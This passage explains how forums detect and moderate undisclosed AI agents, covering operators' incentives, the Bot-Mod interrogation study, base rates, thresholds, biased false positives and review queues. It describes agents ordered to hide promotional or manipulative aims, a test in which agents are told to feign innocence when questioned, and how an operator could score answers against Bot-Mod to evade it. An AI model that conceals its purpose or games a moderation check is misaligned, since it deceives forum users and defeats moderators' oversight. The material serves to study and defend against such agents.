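Suppose the hypothetical forum allows a declared agent 10 comments a day, while a hidden one could post 50. Over 30 days, *D* is 300 comments and *H* is 1,500. If the forum catches hidden agents on their first day and the operator loses nothing else, declaring is the better choice only when *p* is above 80%. Raising the limit for declared agents to 30 comments a day lowers that threshold to 40%. Relaxing the limit may be easier for the forum than doubling its detection rate, although the forum would also have to accept more automated comments.

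Real operators differ in how much they stand to lose. A company that sells a well-known agent risks its reputation, so *L* is large and declaring the agent makes sense even under strict limits. For someone who promotes a water filter through disposable accounts, *L* is close to the price of a new account.

Reddit's recent changes give bot developers reasons both to register and to hide. An unregistered bot that uses the API will lose access. But registered bots also have to move, to a platform that Engadget describes as more tightly controlled than the API, and their developers may have to rewrite code that has worked for years. An undisclosed agent that clicks through the website needs no API access, so the deadline doesn't affect it.

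The human check can further weaken the incentive to register. An account that Reddit has asked to verify or register can regain its place in recommendations by doing either. Registering adds a label, and individual communities may not welcome labelled accounts, whereas verifying by unlocking a phone takes a few seconds and adds no label. An operator who is willing to break the rules can therefore take the easier option, which gives Reddit less information.

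Signed requests have a similar difficulty, because signing may help a crawler get access or a price for it, but also makes the crawler easy to refuse. Crawlbase, which sells web-crawling services and so has an interest in the matter, notes that Cloudflare began accepting signatures on the same day it started blocking AI crawlers by default and opened a trial that lets sites charge them. Forums that want agents to declare themselves need to offer something that hidden agents can't get, such as higher limits or a warning to the operator before any restriction.

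### Bot-Mod

Agents sometimes admit what they are, as one that edited Wikipedia did. Agents instructed to conceal their purpose are harder to question. In *Moderation by Interrogation*, Al-Lawati, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a program called Bot-Mod to question such agents. It asks an agent a few questions and estimates which purpose would best explain its answers, even if the answers sound innocent.

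They developed it with material from the agents' network Moltbook. Bot-Mod therefore takes for granted that an agent runs the account, and tries to infer what the agent is there to do. It considers five possible intents:

| Intent | What the agent is doing |
|---|---|
| Organic contribution | Taking part in the discussion with no hidden aim |
| Subtle promotion | Steering readers to a product or service it benefits from, without seeming to advertise |
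| Narrative pushing | Advancing a political or ideological position while sounding even-handed |
| Elicitation | Getting others to reveal credentials or settings, or to carry out actions, through routine-looking requests |
| Spam | Posting irrelevant offers, links or filler while sounding helpful |

Bot-Mod counts organic contribution as benign and the other four as malicious.

**Starting probabilities.** A separate language model, the moderator model, reads the post and chooses the most likely of five intent labels. Bot-Mod uses the probability the model gave each label. These probabilities tend to be far too confident, so Bot-Mod flattens them by raising each to the power 1/7.86 and rescaling. If the model gives "spam" 1,000 times the probability of "organic contribution", the flattened ratio is about 2.4 to 1, so the post alone rarely decides the case.

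Bot-Mod asks up to three questions. It first asks about the agent's process, such as how it chose where to post and what it did next. It then asks for specifics that a moderator could check, such as the exact links the agent has shared and the threads where it shared them. Finally, it makes a confident claim, for instance that the agent is serving a goal outside the conversation, and invites the agent to correct it. Interviewers call this last approach the Scharff technique. Bot-Mod picks each question at random from four versions so that an agent can't prepare for the exact wording.

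**Updating.** After each answer, Bot-Mod gives the moderator model five roles in turn, one for each intent. In each role it calculates how probable the agent's actual answer would have been if the model had been writing with that intent. It averages over the length of the answer, so long answers don't count for more. Some roles make almost any answer look likely, so Bot-Mod also subtracts the usual score for that role and type of question, which it learned from unrelated training cases. In words, the rule is:

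new probability of an intent = old probability × exp(weight × (score of the answer − usual score)), rescaled so that the five probabilities add up to 1

In symbols:

Pₖ(t) ∝ Pₖ₋₁(t) × exp(β [ℓₖ(t) − μ(t)])

Here *t* is the intent, *k* is the question number, ℓₖ(t) is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) in the answer, μ(t) is the usual value of ℓₖ(t), and β is a weight of 15.4 fitted to the training cases.

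Suppose the water-filter account starts at 60% organic contribution and 40% subtle promotion, leaving out the other intents for simplicity. Its first answer scores 0.05 above the usual value for promotion and 0.05 below it for organic contribution. The multiplier is exp(0.77), or about 2.16, for promotion and exp(−0.77), or about 0.46, for organic contribution. Multiplying gives 0.86 and 0.28, which rescale to about 76% for promotion and 24% for organic contribution.

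Bot-Mod stops questioning an agent when it assigns at least 98% probability to the agent being malicious or to it being benign, or when it has asked three questions. It then flags the agent as malicious if the four malicious intents have a combined probability of at least 50%, and names the most likely of them.

#### How well it worked

Al-Lawati and colleagues had no confirmed list of malicious Moltbook agents, so they created their own agents. GPT-5 wrote instructions for agents with each intent, and those for malicious agents included orders to pursue their aim covertly. GPT-5.1 checked that the instructions matched the intent. Three small open models then acted as the agents, writing posts and replying to real Moltbook posts. One test set used the same seven Moltbook communities as the training cases, and the other used six new ones, including politics, art and travel. About 44% of the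 test items were malicious.

The main measure is a composite F1 score that combines the F1 for telling malicious agents from benign ones with the F1 for naming the right kind of malice, giving more weight to the first. Bot-Mod scored 0.736 on familiar communities and 0.684 on unfamiliar ones, 22% and 14% above the best baseline. That baseline ran the same moderator model on the post eleven times and took the majority verdict. In the table, "found" is the share of malicious agents flagged and "wrongly flagged" is the share of benign ones.

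| Method | Familiar: composite F1 | Found | Wrongly flagged | Unfamiliar: composite F1 | Found | Wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of eleven readings of the post | 0.602 | 50% | 5% | 0.600 | 54% | 9% |
| Same questions, with a model judging the answers | 0.655 | 64% | 14% | 0.661 | 70% | 15% |
| Bot-Mod | 0.736 | 67% | 9% | 0.684 | 58% | 7% |

Most of the improvement over reading the post alone came from asking the questions. The scoring method mattered less in unfamiliar communities, where Bot-Mod's lead in composite F1 over a model that just judged the answers was within the margin of error. The judging model found more malicious agents there but flagged twice as many benign ones. The questions helped most with comments, which were less than half as long as posts and gave the moderator model less information.

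Bot-Mod still missed a third of the malicious agents on familiar communities and about 42% on unfamiliar ones. It most often mistook narrative pushing and elicitation for ordinary participation, presumably because agents doing either stay on topic. On familiar communities, Bot-Mod wrongly flagged 9% of benign agents with Qwen3 as the moderator model, but between 27% and 35% with Llama 3.1 or Mistral 7B. A forum that swapped the model without retesting could triple its false positives.

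The researchers also tested a simple evasion. After each malicious agent had written its post, they added a line to its instructions telling it to behave benignly if a moderator questioned it. Bot-Mod found slightly more of these agents than before, 70.6% instead of 67.2% on familiar communities. The researchers attribute this to agents sounding less like real participants when they suddenly protest their innocence. The model that judged the answers accepted these denials and found 11 to 13 percentage points fewer.

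One added sentence is a weak attack, though. A determined operator could give the agent a detailed cover story, with links and a posting history. Bot-Mod's method is public and its moderator model is freely available, so the operator could also have the agent draft many answers, score them as Bot-Mod does, and send the one that looks most like organic contribution. Al-Lawati and colleagues leave stronger adversaries to future work.

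#### Cost and limits

A case took no human time and averaged 2.85 questions and about 18 calls to the moderator model. Only about one case in ten ended before the third question. Lowering the stopping level from 98% to 90% cut the average to 1.8 questions. Bot-Mod still distinguished malicious agents from benign ones as well as before, but it became worse at naming the intent.

Only about a fifth of cases reached 98% confidence. Bot-Mod was right in 93% of those, so its stated confidence was somewhat too high. One likely reason is that the update treats the answers as independent evidence, although they come from the same agent in the same conversation. This is the same problem as with the office workers' shared traits. In the remaining cases Bot-Mod was right about three-quarters of the time, and a forum would be unwise to restrict an account on that basis alone.

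The study's constructed agents are probably easier to sort than real ones. Each had one clear intent from a list of five, and Bot-Mod would assign a new kind of malicious intent to the nearest category. The study does not cover agents that have mixed purposes or do harm by accident while following harmless instructions. The agents also ran on small models, and more capable ones may conceal their aims better. There is some evidence that Bot-Mod also works in other settings. On a separate collection of simulated LinkedIn conversations, in which agents posed as recruiters or journalists to extract information, it reached an F1 of 0.867 without refitting, against 0.795 for the best alternative.

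Using Bot-Mod on a forum where most accounts belong to people would be a bigger step, because it learned which scores are usual from language models' answers and the researchers did not test it on human ones. Someone who recommends a water filter because she likes it might reply to an accusation of hidden motives with two annoyed words, or not at all. An operator could also answer for the agent. Judging the operator's answers might help the forum stop advertising, but it would not help it find out who writes the posts.

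## False alarms, missed agents and where to set the threshold

The hypothetical forum has 10,000 active accounts. People run 9,800 of them, and the other 200 are undisclosed agents, which the forum forbids. Its software scores every account, and the moderators have to choose between two thresholds for flagging. The loose threshold catches 180 agents but also flags 196 people, while the strict one catches 140 agents and flags 49 people.

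### Counting the flags

| | Loose threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Agents flagged | 180 of 200 (90%) | 140 of 200 (70%) |
| Agents missed | 20 | 60 |
| People flagged | 196 of 9,800 (2%) | 49 of 9,800 (0.5%) |
| Total flags | 376 | 189 |
| Precision | 180 / 376 = 48% | 140 / 189 = 74% |

The loose list includes 2% of the people on the forum and 90% of the agents. Because the forum has 49 people for every agent, most accounts on the list belong to people.

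Loosening the threshold flags another 187 accounts, of which 40 are agents and 147 are people, so only 21% of the extra flags are correct. The share for all flags at the loose threshold is higher, at 48%, because it includes the 189 clearer cases that the strict threshold also flags.

Overall accuracy, the share of all accounts that the software classifies correctly, is a poor guide when agents are rare. The strict threshold scores 98.9% and the loose one 97.8%. Software that never flagged any account would score 98%.

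### When agents are rarer or more common

Precision depends on three numbers: the base rate *b*, the share of agents caught *c*, and the share of people wrongly flagged *f*.

precision = (b × c) / (b × c + (1 − b) × f)

The table keeps the detector the same and changes only the number of agents.

| Agents among 10,000 accounts | Precision, loose | Precision, strict |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (0.1%) | 4% | 12% |
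| 50 (0.5%) | 18% | 41% |
| 200 (2%) | 48% | 74% |
| 1,000 (10%) | 83% | 94% |
| 4,300 (43%) | 97% | 99% |

The last row is close to the mix in the test set of *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection*, where bots made up about 43% of 730 accounts. Researchers use such mixes because they need plenty of bots to measure how well detection works, but the precision they find will not hold on a forum where 2% of accounts are bots.

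The same goes for the probability that a classifier gives to a single account. Suppose a classifier trained on accounts that were 43% bots rates an account as 90% likely to be one. The starting odds were about 3 to 4 and the final odds are 9 to 1, so the account's traits multiplied the odds by roughly 12. On the forum, where the starting odds are 1 to 49, the same traits bring them to about 12 to 49, a probability of 20%.

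Reports from users need the same correction. In the experiment by La Gatta et al., 80 of 305 accounts were bots. Among accounts that one participant reported, 47% were bots, and among the seven accounts with four reports, six were. If reports on the forum were equally strong evidence, an account with one report would have a 5% chance of being an agent, and an account with four reports about 26%. Seven accounts are too few for a firm figure, but four reports clearly leave much more doubt where agents are rare. Participants never reported 38 of the 80 bots.

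Base rates differ a lot between sites, at least for text. Gilbert (2026), in *Millions of Volunteers Are Keeping the Internet Human. For Now*, cites estimates that AI generates up to 40% of the content on LinkedIn and about 5% on Reddit and Wikipedia. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* put the share of pages with AI-written or AI-edited text at 11.6% on the web's best-connected sites and 27.5% on the least connected. These are shares of text, much of which people may have posted themselves, so they are weak evidence of how many accounts are agents. The differences are still a good reason not to copy another site's threshold.

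#### Estimating the numbers on a real forum

A real forum doesn't know that it has 200 agents. It can estimate the base rate from the share of accounts flagged, if it knows how often its detector errs:

b = (share flagged − f) / (c − f)

With the loose threshold, this gives (3.76% − 2%) / (90% − 2%), which is 2%. But if the detector really flags 3% of people instead of 2%, the same 376 flags imply only about 87 agents, less than half the original estimate, and the precision of the list falls from 48% to 21%. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used a more elaborate version of this correction, taking its false positive rates from pages older than 2022 and letting them vary with language, length and type of site.

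The share of agents caught is harder to learn, because nobody complains about an agent they haven't noticed. A forum can estimate it by planting its own agents and counting how many its software flags. According to the University of Notre Dame's *Social media platforms aren't doing enough to stop harmful AI bots*, researchers tried to post from a bot on eight platforms and succeeded on all of them, although Meta's platforms suspended them three times first. Every test bot was still live when the study came out. The result is dated, because the bots used GPT-4o, and their harmless posts gave the platforms little to object to. If a forum planted 20 agents and its software flagged 18, the catch rate would look like 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. The rate would also be lower for operators who hide their agents better than the forum's testers do.

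Moderators can check precision by reviewing a sample of flagged accounts, but their verdicts are uncertain too. Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026), in *The Gray Area*, studied 4.3 million moderation log entries from 24 Reddit communities and found that moderators disputed one case in seven. Those cases covered all kinds of rules, so disagreement over whether an account is automated may be more or less common. Either way, a forum shouldn't treat one moderator's opinion as the truth.

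### The cost of being wrong

A flag does not limit anyone, so a forum can accept many mistaken flags. It needs to be much surer before it restricts an account without review. How sure it needs to be depends on C_wrong, the harm of restricting a person or a permitted agent, and C_miss, the harm of leaving an unwanted agent unrestricted.

Let *p* be the probability that an account is an unwanted agent. Restricting it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_wrong, because that is the chance of hitting the wrong target times the harm. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of p × C_miss. Restriction is the better choice when

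(1 − p) × C_wrong < p × C_miss

Adding p × C_wrong to both sides gives C_wrong < p × (C_wrong + C_miss), and therefore

p > C_wrong / (C_wrong + C_miss)

The threshold depends only on how bad a wrongful restriction is relative to a missed agent. If a wrongful restriction is nine times as bad, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. If the two are equally bad, it is 0.5, and if a missed agent is four times as bad, it is 0.2.

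Under this rule, the forum's best policy can be to do nothing. The table shows the total harm if the forum restricted everyone on a list without reviewing them, counting one missed agent as one unit of harm.

| Harm of a wrongful restriction | Restrict nobody | Restrict the strict list | Restrict the loose list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times a miss | 200 | 501 | 1,784 |
| Equal to a miss | 200 | 109 | 216 |
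| One fifth of a miss | 200 | 70 | 59 |

If a wrongful restriction is nine times as harmful as a miss, restricting the agents on the strict list does more than twice the harm of leaving all 200 agents in place. Restricting the strict list is the best of the three policies only when a wrongful restriction is between about 0.27 and 2.9 times as harmful as a miss.

The forum could still restrict the accounts with the highest scores and leave the rest to its moderators. If an even stricter threshold catches 80 agents, it can wrongly restrict at most eight of the 9,800 people to keep precision at 90%. Under the 3/*n* rule, the forum would have to test the software on about 3,700 accounts known to be human, without a single error, before it could trust a false-positive rate that low. Even then, 90% would only be the average for the restricted accounts, and those just above the threshold would be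 less than 90% likely to be agents.

A platform can also be stricter by requiring several signals before it flags an account. *Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) searched 174,458 agent accounts for "puppets" (coordinated inauthentic accounts) using four signals: volume, bursts of posts, duplicated content and synchronised posting. Of these accounts, 66.1% had at least one signal, 37.0% had at least two, and under 0.1% had three or more. The last drop is mostly because an account with three signals must have volume or synchronised posting among them, and those two signals flagged only 410 and 27 accounts. A manual check of 200 accounts with at least one signal found that 94% were rightly flagged, which is just above the 0.9 threshold. On a forum with few puppets, a smaller share of the flagged accounts would be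 puppets.

### Who sets the costs

Hardly any platform writes down C_wrong and C_miss, but whoever configures the software sets them anyway. Android Authority's *Reddit is letting AI decide when your post breaks the rules* (2026) reports that Reddit's Rules Hub uses AI to judge whether a post breaks the intent of a community's rules, and that each community's moderators choose whether it flags suspected violations for review or removes them automatically. A moderator who picks automatic removal accepts the tool's mistakes in exchange for fewer misses and less work, and the people whose posts it wrongly removes have no say in that choice.

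Gilbert, a researcher who also moderates r/AskHistorians, describes how both missed agents and false alarms harm that community. It requires long, expert answers, which take time to write, while Reddit's voting system favours early ones. An AI answer posted within minutes takes attention from the historian who is still writing, and removing it the next day doesn't give that attention back. But the community also depends on a small number of experts, and Gilbert has seen people withdraw after moderators falsely accused them of using AI. On a board for jokes, either error might do little harm.

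The cost rule also treats each miss as separate, which is wrong if agents do more damage together. Search Engine Journal's *Authentic Human Conversation™* recounts that the relaunched Digg closed in March 2026 after two months. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, wrote that the company had banned tens of thousands of accounts and used its own tools and outside vendors' without stopping the bots. Once readers start to leave because they can't tell who is real, each additional agent does more harm than the one before, and a forum in that position has reason to accept more wrongful restrictions. Wrongful bans can also do wider harm, which is a reason to restrict fewer accounts, since a member who watches a friend lose an account by mistake may post less.

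A marketplace can measure some of its costs in money. If wrongly blocking a payment loses a 20-euro margin and missing a fraud loses 180 euros, the threshold for blocking is 20 / (20 + 180) = 0.1. If wrongly closing a seller's whole shop loses 5,000 euros in trade and missing the fraud still loses 180 euros, the threshold for closing the shop is about 0.97. The marketplace therefore needs different thresholds for different restrictions. So does the forum, where a day of slower posting does far less harm than a ban.

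Automation is normal on an API, so failing to detect a program matters only if it overloads the service or misuses the data. Slowing a legitimate customer for a few minutes does little harm, so the threshold for it can be low. Cutting the customer off could break a product that thousands of other people use, so it calls for much stronger evidence.

### Why errors come in batches

The calculations so far assume that wrongful flags are independent. If they were, the strict threshold would wrongly flag about 49 people, and the number would rarely fall outside 35 to 63. But a pattern rule flags everything that matches a fixed pattern, so a rule that wrongly flags one post also wrongly flags every post like it.

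Suppose a forum flags any account that posts the same text in three sections within an hour. In ordinary weeks this catches only spammers. Then a river floods, someone posts a warning listing closed campsites, and 300 members copy it into every section they use. The rule flags all 300 within an afternoon. Tests on data from ordinary weeks would have shown no false alarms.

Image matching has the same weakness. PetaPixel's *Discord Banned Around 8,200 Users for Posting Inoffensive Images of Grids* (2026) describes perceptual hashing, a common technique. The software turns an image grey, shrinks it, divides it into squares and codes each square by its brightness relative to its neighbours. The same image always produces the same code, so a platform can recognise a known harmful picture without human review. But if the software mistakes a harmless picture for a harmful one, it will repeat the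 mistake every time anyone posts that picture.

Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, uses software that compares uploads with known harmful material. In 2026, the software wrongly matched images including chessboards and Minecraft inventories, which are grids of small squares. One user said the system had flagged a Minecraft screenshot as child sexual abuse material and permanently suspended the account, according to Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*.

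These matches should only have paused an account's uploads while a staff member looked at the image, according to Discord's explanation, quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*. A bug instead banned the accounts before anyone had reviewed them. Reviewers then cleared the accounts, but the same bug kept the bans in place. Discord counted about 8,200 affected accounts from May, plus 200 more over one weekend in early July.

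Under the cost rule, C_wrong is low for a short pause, so a loose match is enough to justify one. The bug triggered bans at a threshold that made sense only for pauses. Human review did not help because the reviewers' decisions had no effect on the accounts.

Discord did not act publicly until users had compared their experiences. Stanislav Vishnevskiy, the company's chief technology officer, attributed only the 200 bans on that weekend to grid-like images and about 8,000 to other harmless images, so headlines that blamed grids for all the bans were wrong. The 200 users banned over grids could see what they had in common, but the other 8,000 bans, if spread evenly over two months, would have come to over 100 a day with no obvious link between them. Discord said it had restored everyone, but a community note on its post disputed this, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone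 affected by this bug*.

TechIssuesToday reported that an earlier wave of Discord bans apparently began with one announcement of a new costume in the game Marvel Rivals. Support staff lifted the bans of users who explained the connection. A user banned over a harmless image that nobody else had posted would have had no such explanation.

Reddit's error in April 2026 affected posts instead of accounts. Ars Technica's *AI isn't enough to protect social media communities from AI* (2026) reported that alerts flooded the r/AskHistorians moderators' chat channel after an automated system removed dozens of the community's posts and comments, some of them ten years old. No modern agent could have written the oldest, which predate ChatGPT by years. Running a rule over an archive can produce ten years' worth of mistakes at once, while checking only new posts produces them a few at a time.

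Both cases affected people, but permitted AI agents could be even more exposed to batch errors, because agents that run on the same software tend to behave alike. Three agents in the study by Wang and colleagues shared a browser fingerprint, so a rule against that fingerprint would have blocked all three for what any one of them did. If the platform records which rule caused each restriction, though, it can undo all of a mistaken rule's restrictions together.

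### Who is wrongly flagged

Some people are more likely than others to be wrongly flagged. Suppose 1,000 of the forum's 9,800 people write in a second language, and the strict threshold flags 2% of them (20 people) and 0.33% of the other 8,800 (29 people). The total is still 49 and the overall rate is still 0.5%, but the second-language writers, about a tenth of the people, receive about 40% of the wrongful flags.

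*Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes the best-known evidence of such a gap, a 2023 study of seven detectors. They wrongly classified more than half of a set of English-test essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated, but were nearly perfect on essays by American 13- and 14-year-olds. This is probably because many detectors look for predictable wording, and people with a limited vocabulary tend to choose common, predictable words. The detectors flagged far fewer of the non-native essays after the researchers had ChatGPT enrich their vocabulary, so using AI could lower a writer's risk of being falsely flagged.

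Newer work shows that the false positive rate on non-native speakers' writing depends heavily on the detector. In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) ran 13 freely available detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written before ChatGPT. The false positive rates ranged from 0.0% for Binoculars to 100% for a simple method based on word ranks, with Fast-DetectGPT at 25.2%. On versions of the same manuscripts that native speakers had edited by hand, Fast-DetectGPT's rate rose to 31.6%, while that of another detector, MAGE, fell from 16.7% to 7.6%.

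Human editing can make a text look more or less machine-written, depending on which detector a forum uses. The study has no comparison group of native writers, and manuscripts are much longer than forum comments. A low false positive rate is also little evidence on its own that a detector works, since a detector that never flags anything has a rate of zero.

Autistic people have reported similar false accusations. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, ran about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector that OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from communities for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from general ones. When they cut every post to 300 words, the rates were 1.7% and 1.2%. The gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance. They could only guess who was autistic from where people posted, and the detector is too old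 for these results to show how current products behave.

Human judgement doesn't remove the bias. Gilbert reports that the people accused of being AI on r/AskHistorians are often English learners, especially from former Commonwealth countries, and people with disabilities. One was a famous historian with a long record in the community. These are a moderator's observations, not counts, but they fit the detector studies.

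There is less evidence on people who use assistive tools. Detectors that look for mouse movement could clearly mistake people who navigate by keyboard for agents, but neither browser study measured that risk.

The more often people post, the more likely they are to be wrongly flagged at least once. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* found higher false positive rates per applicant than per essay, because each applicant submitted several essays and any of them could trigger a detector. If the forum's text detector wrongly flags 0.5% of human posts and the errors are independent, someone with 20 posts has a 10% chance of at least one flag, and someone with 100 posts has a 39% chance. A forum that marks an account after a single suspicious post will eventually mark many of its most active members. Averaging the detector's scores across an account's posts avoids this for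 most people.

Separate thresholds for different groups would even out some of these errors. *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026) found that a single threshold produced very different false positive rates on different kinds of text, and concluded that a group such as non-native writers needs its own calibration. But a forum usually doesn't know anyone's first language, and if it asked, an operator could claim whichever group had the more lenient threshold. A forum could more easily withhold a verdict when the evidence is weak, which the paper's method also allows. The paper recommends against basing any decision about an individual on a short-text detector alone.

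### Percentages without totals

If the forum moved from the loose threshold to the strict one, wrongful flags would fall by 75%, from 196 to 49, but missed agents would triple, from 20 to 60. Platforms often describe their progress in percentages, and the forum could truthfully announce the 75% reduction without mentioning the increase in missed agents.

Meta's statement that its newer systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people doesn't separate wrongful removals from misses. Chen reported that Reddit users' exposure to spam fell 20%, but this could be due to better filters, spammers sending less, or stricter filters that also removed more legitimate posts. In March 2026, Tumblr wrongly banned fewer than 200 accounts, including some belonging to trans users, and then disabled the automated system responsible. According to The Verge (2026), the company said there was no evidence that trans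 users were disproportionately affected. To check that, an outsider would need to know how many of the banned accounts belonged to trans users and what share of Tumblr's users are trans.

A low error rate can also produce many mistakes. TikTok confirmed 97.6% of its automated decisions as correct in late 2025. If the same rate held for the roughly 98 million uploads it removed automatically in the EU in the first half of 2026, about 2.3 million of those removals were mistakes.

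Discord's 8,400 wrongful bans equal about 0.004% of its more than 200 million monthly users, but most of those users never encountered the image-matching system. Judging the system's accuracy requires knowing how many of the accounts it flagged in those weeks had posted harmful images. If 80,000 had, about one flag in ten was wrong, but if only 800 had, more than nine in ten were wrong.

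## Sharing out scarce review time

Flagging an account on the hypothetical forum takes almost no effort, but checking one takes a moderator's time. Suppose the moderators can do 200 reviews a day in total, and the flags counted earlier arrive every day instead of once. The moderators then get 376 cases a day under the loose threshold and 189 under the strict one.

With the loose threshold, the backlog grows by 176 cases a day. After 30 days, 5,280 cases are waiting, and a new case at the back of the queue will wait about 26 days. The moderators also find fewer agents. If they take cases in order of arrival, about 96 of the 200 accounts they review each day (48%) are agents. With the strict threshold they find 140, because they get through the whole list.

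Sorting the loose list by score would avoid this loss but gain very little. The moderators would review the 189 accounts on the strict list and 11 others, and only about two of those 11 would be agents.

### Waiting times

Utilisation is the share of available review time that arriving cases take up. With the strict threshold it is 189 / 200, or 94.5%. The moderators can keep up on average, but cases still wait because they arrive unevenly and some take longer than others.

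Little's law connects the length of a queue to the time spent in it, for any queue that isn't growing steadily:

cases in the system = cases arriving per day × days each case spends in the system

The system includes the case under review as well as those waiting. The law holds whatever order the moderators work in, but you can use it to find the waiting time only if you know the number of cases, and vice versa. Finding both requires a second equation from a model of the queue.

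The simplest model treats the moderators as one team that takes cases from a single queue in order of arrival. Cases arrive at random, and review times vary randomly, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Let λ be the number of cases that arrive per day, μ the number the team can review per day, L the average number of cases in the system and W the average time a case spends there, in days. A new case finds L others ahead of it on average. It has to wait for their reviews and then its own, and each takes 1/μ days on average:

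W = (L + 1) / μ

Little's law says that L = λ × W. Putting that into the equation and solving for W gives the single-queue formula:

W = 1 / (μ − λ)

With the strict threshold, W is 1 / (200 − 189), or about 0.09 days, which is a little over two hours if moderators are on duty around the clock. By Little's law, about 17 cases are in the system on average (189 × 0.09). The table shows other loads for the same 200 reviews a day.

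| Cases a day | Utilisation | Cases in the system | Mean time in the system (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% | 1 | 0.01 |
| 160 | 80% | 4 | 0.025 |
| 180 | 90% | 9 | 0.05 |
| 189 | 94.5% | 17 | 0.09 |
| 198 | 99% | 99 | 0.5 |
| 199 | 99.5% | 199 | 1 |

Going from 189 cases a day to 199 adds about 5% to the work but makes the mean time to resolve a case 11 times as long, because the delay depends on spare capacity, which falls from 11 reviews a day to one. If 50 extra cases arrive one morning, a team with 40 spare reviews a day clears them in just over a day, while a team with 11 needs four and a half days. Quiet periods don't make up for this, because moderators can't review cases that haven't arrived.

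Actual delays on a forum would often be longer than the formula predicts, because wrongful flags come in batches and moderators are sometimes absent. If the rule against repeated posts flagged the 300 members who shared a flood warning, the moderators would need about 27 days to clear them with 11 spare reviews a day. If one of five equally busy moderators takes a week off, capacity falls to 160 reviews a day and about 200 cases pile up, which take another two and a half weeks to clear.

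Facebook found the standard formulas too simple for its review queues. *QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes a simulator that the company built to replace them. It replays past cases one by one, accounting for reviewers' schedules, languages and skills, and for the transfer of cases between queues. Facebook could use it to test a change before hiring or retraining anyone.

In one example, reviewers in Texas handled one queue, and managers considered giving them a second. With the second queue, the work rose from 1,601 hours to 1,653 while reviewer hours stayed at 1,660, so utilisation rose from 96.4% to 99.6%. Mean turnaround time rose about sevenfold, from 189 seconds to 1,343. The single-queue formula predicts about an eightfold rise. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, since Makhijani and colleagues disguised numbers in their plots to protect company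 information and say the plots show only direction.

A forum could plan to fill about 80% of its review time, leaving the rest free for surges. This means raising the threshold and missing more agents on ordinary days.

Reordering the queue also changes who waits, though it doesn't change the mean wait if all kinds of case take equally long to review on average. Facebook's simulator estimates a "review value" for each case, roughly the harm a review prevents per unit of review time, based on how severe the content is and how many people will probably see it. On the forum, an account that posts in busy threads might go ahead of one that posts in a section nobody reads.

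### Which cases should go to a person

Moderators shouldn't review cases that the software can decide almost as well on its own. The cost rule from the discussion of thresholds can identify these cases if it includes the cost of a review.

Let *p* again be the probability that an account is an unwanted agent. A wrongful restriction costs 9, a missed agent costs 1, and a review costs 0.3. Assume for now that the moderator always reaches the right answer. The forum has three options for each account:

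- leaving it alone costs *p* × 1 on average
- restricting it without review costs (1 − *p*) × 9 on average
- reviewing it costs 0.3

Reviewing has a lower expected loss than leaving the account alone when *p* is above 0.30. It has a lower expected loss than restricting when (1 − *p*) × 9 is more than 0.3, which means *p* is below 1 − 0.3/9, or about 0.97. So the software leaves accounts below 0.30 alone, restricts those above 0.97, and sends the rest to a moderator. In general, the lower threshold is the loss from a review divided by C_miss, and the upper one is 1 minus the ratio of that loss to C_wrong.

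If each review carries a penalty of 0.6, the band narrows to between 0.60 and 0.93. At a penalty of 0.9, both thresholds are 0.90, so the band disappears and the forum is back to the rule without review. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) traces the idea of a fixed penalty for handing over a difficult case to C. K. Chow's 1957 work on character recognition.

Review prevents the most harm when both automatic decisions have the same expected harm, rather than when the software is evenly split. For an account with a *p* of 0.9, both decisions have an expected harm of 0.9. For one with a *p* of 0.5, the best automatic decision is to leave it alone, with an expected harm of 0.5, so reviewing the first account prevents almost twice as much harm.

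The rule also explains why the loose threshold uses moderators' time poorly. Only 21% of the extra accounts it flags are agents, which is below 0.30, so the average extra flag isn't worth a review even at the lower price. On the strict list, 74% of accounts are agents, which falls inside the band at either price.

The cost of a review is the benefit of the other case that the moderator could have reviewed instead. A forum can't look this up in its accounts, especially if its moderators are volunteers. In practice, it can start with a low figure and raise it until the band contains only as many cases as the moderators can handle with some time to spare.

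Suppose moderators also misjudge 5% of people's accounts and 5% of agents' accounts. The expected loss from a review is then 0.3 plus 5% of the harm of the mistake, and the band becomes 0.54 to 0.96. The lower limit rises a lot because most accounts with low scores belong to people, and wrongly restricting a person does a harm of 9. A forum with careless reviewers should therefore send them fewer weakly suspicious accounts.

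### Letting the queue set the price

The two-threshold rule doesn't account for how busy reviewers are. A review delays nobody when the queue is empty, but during a surge it delays every case behind it. For this reason, Lykouris and Weng, two researchers at MIT, criticise the fixed thresholds that platforms typically use. They also object that these thresholds are based only on the average harm of a type of post. If every post of some type is mildly annoying, the type may be borderline, but reviewing one of them would teach the platform nothing new. Reviews are more useful for a type that is usually harmless but occasionally very harmful.

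Their alternative is an algorithm called BACID, short for Balanced Admission Control for Idiosyncrasy and Delay. It works as follows:

1. When a post arrives, the software keeps or removes it immediately, depending on which choice has the lower expected harm for posts of that type.
2. It also sends the post to human review if the expected harm of leaving the decision to the software outweighs the congestion that one more case would add.
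3. When reviewers are free, they take the oldest post of the type with the most cases waiting. BACID adjusts this count for how quickly people can review each type.

The test in step 2 is:

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here *r* is the expected harm per period if the software decides alone, ℓ is the number of periods the post stays in circulation, *Q* is the number of posts of the same type already waiting, and β is a weight. A larger β sends more cases to people and lengthens the queues.

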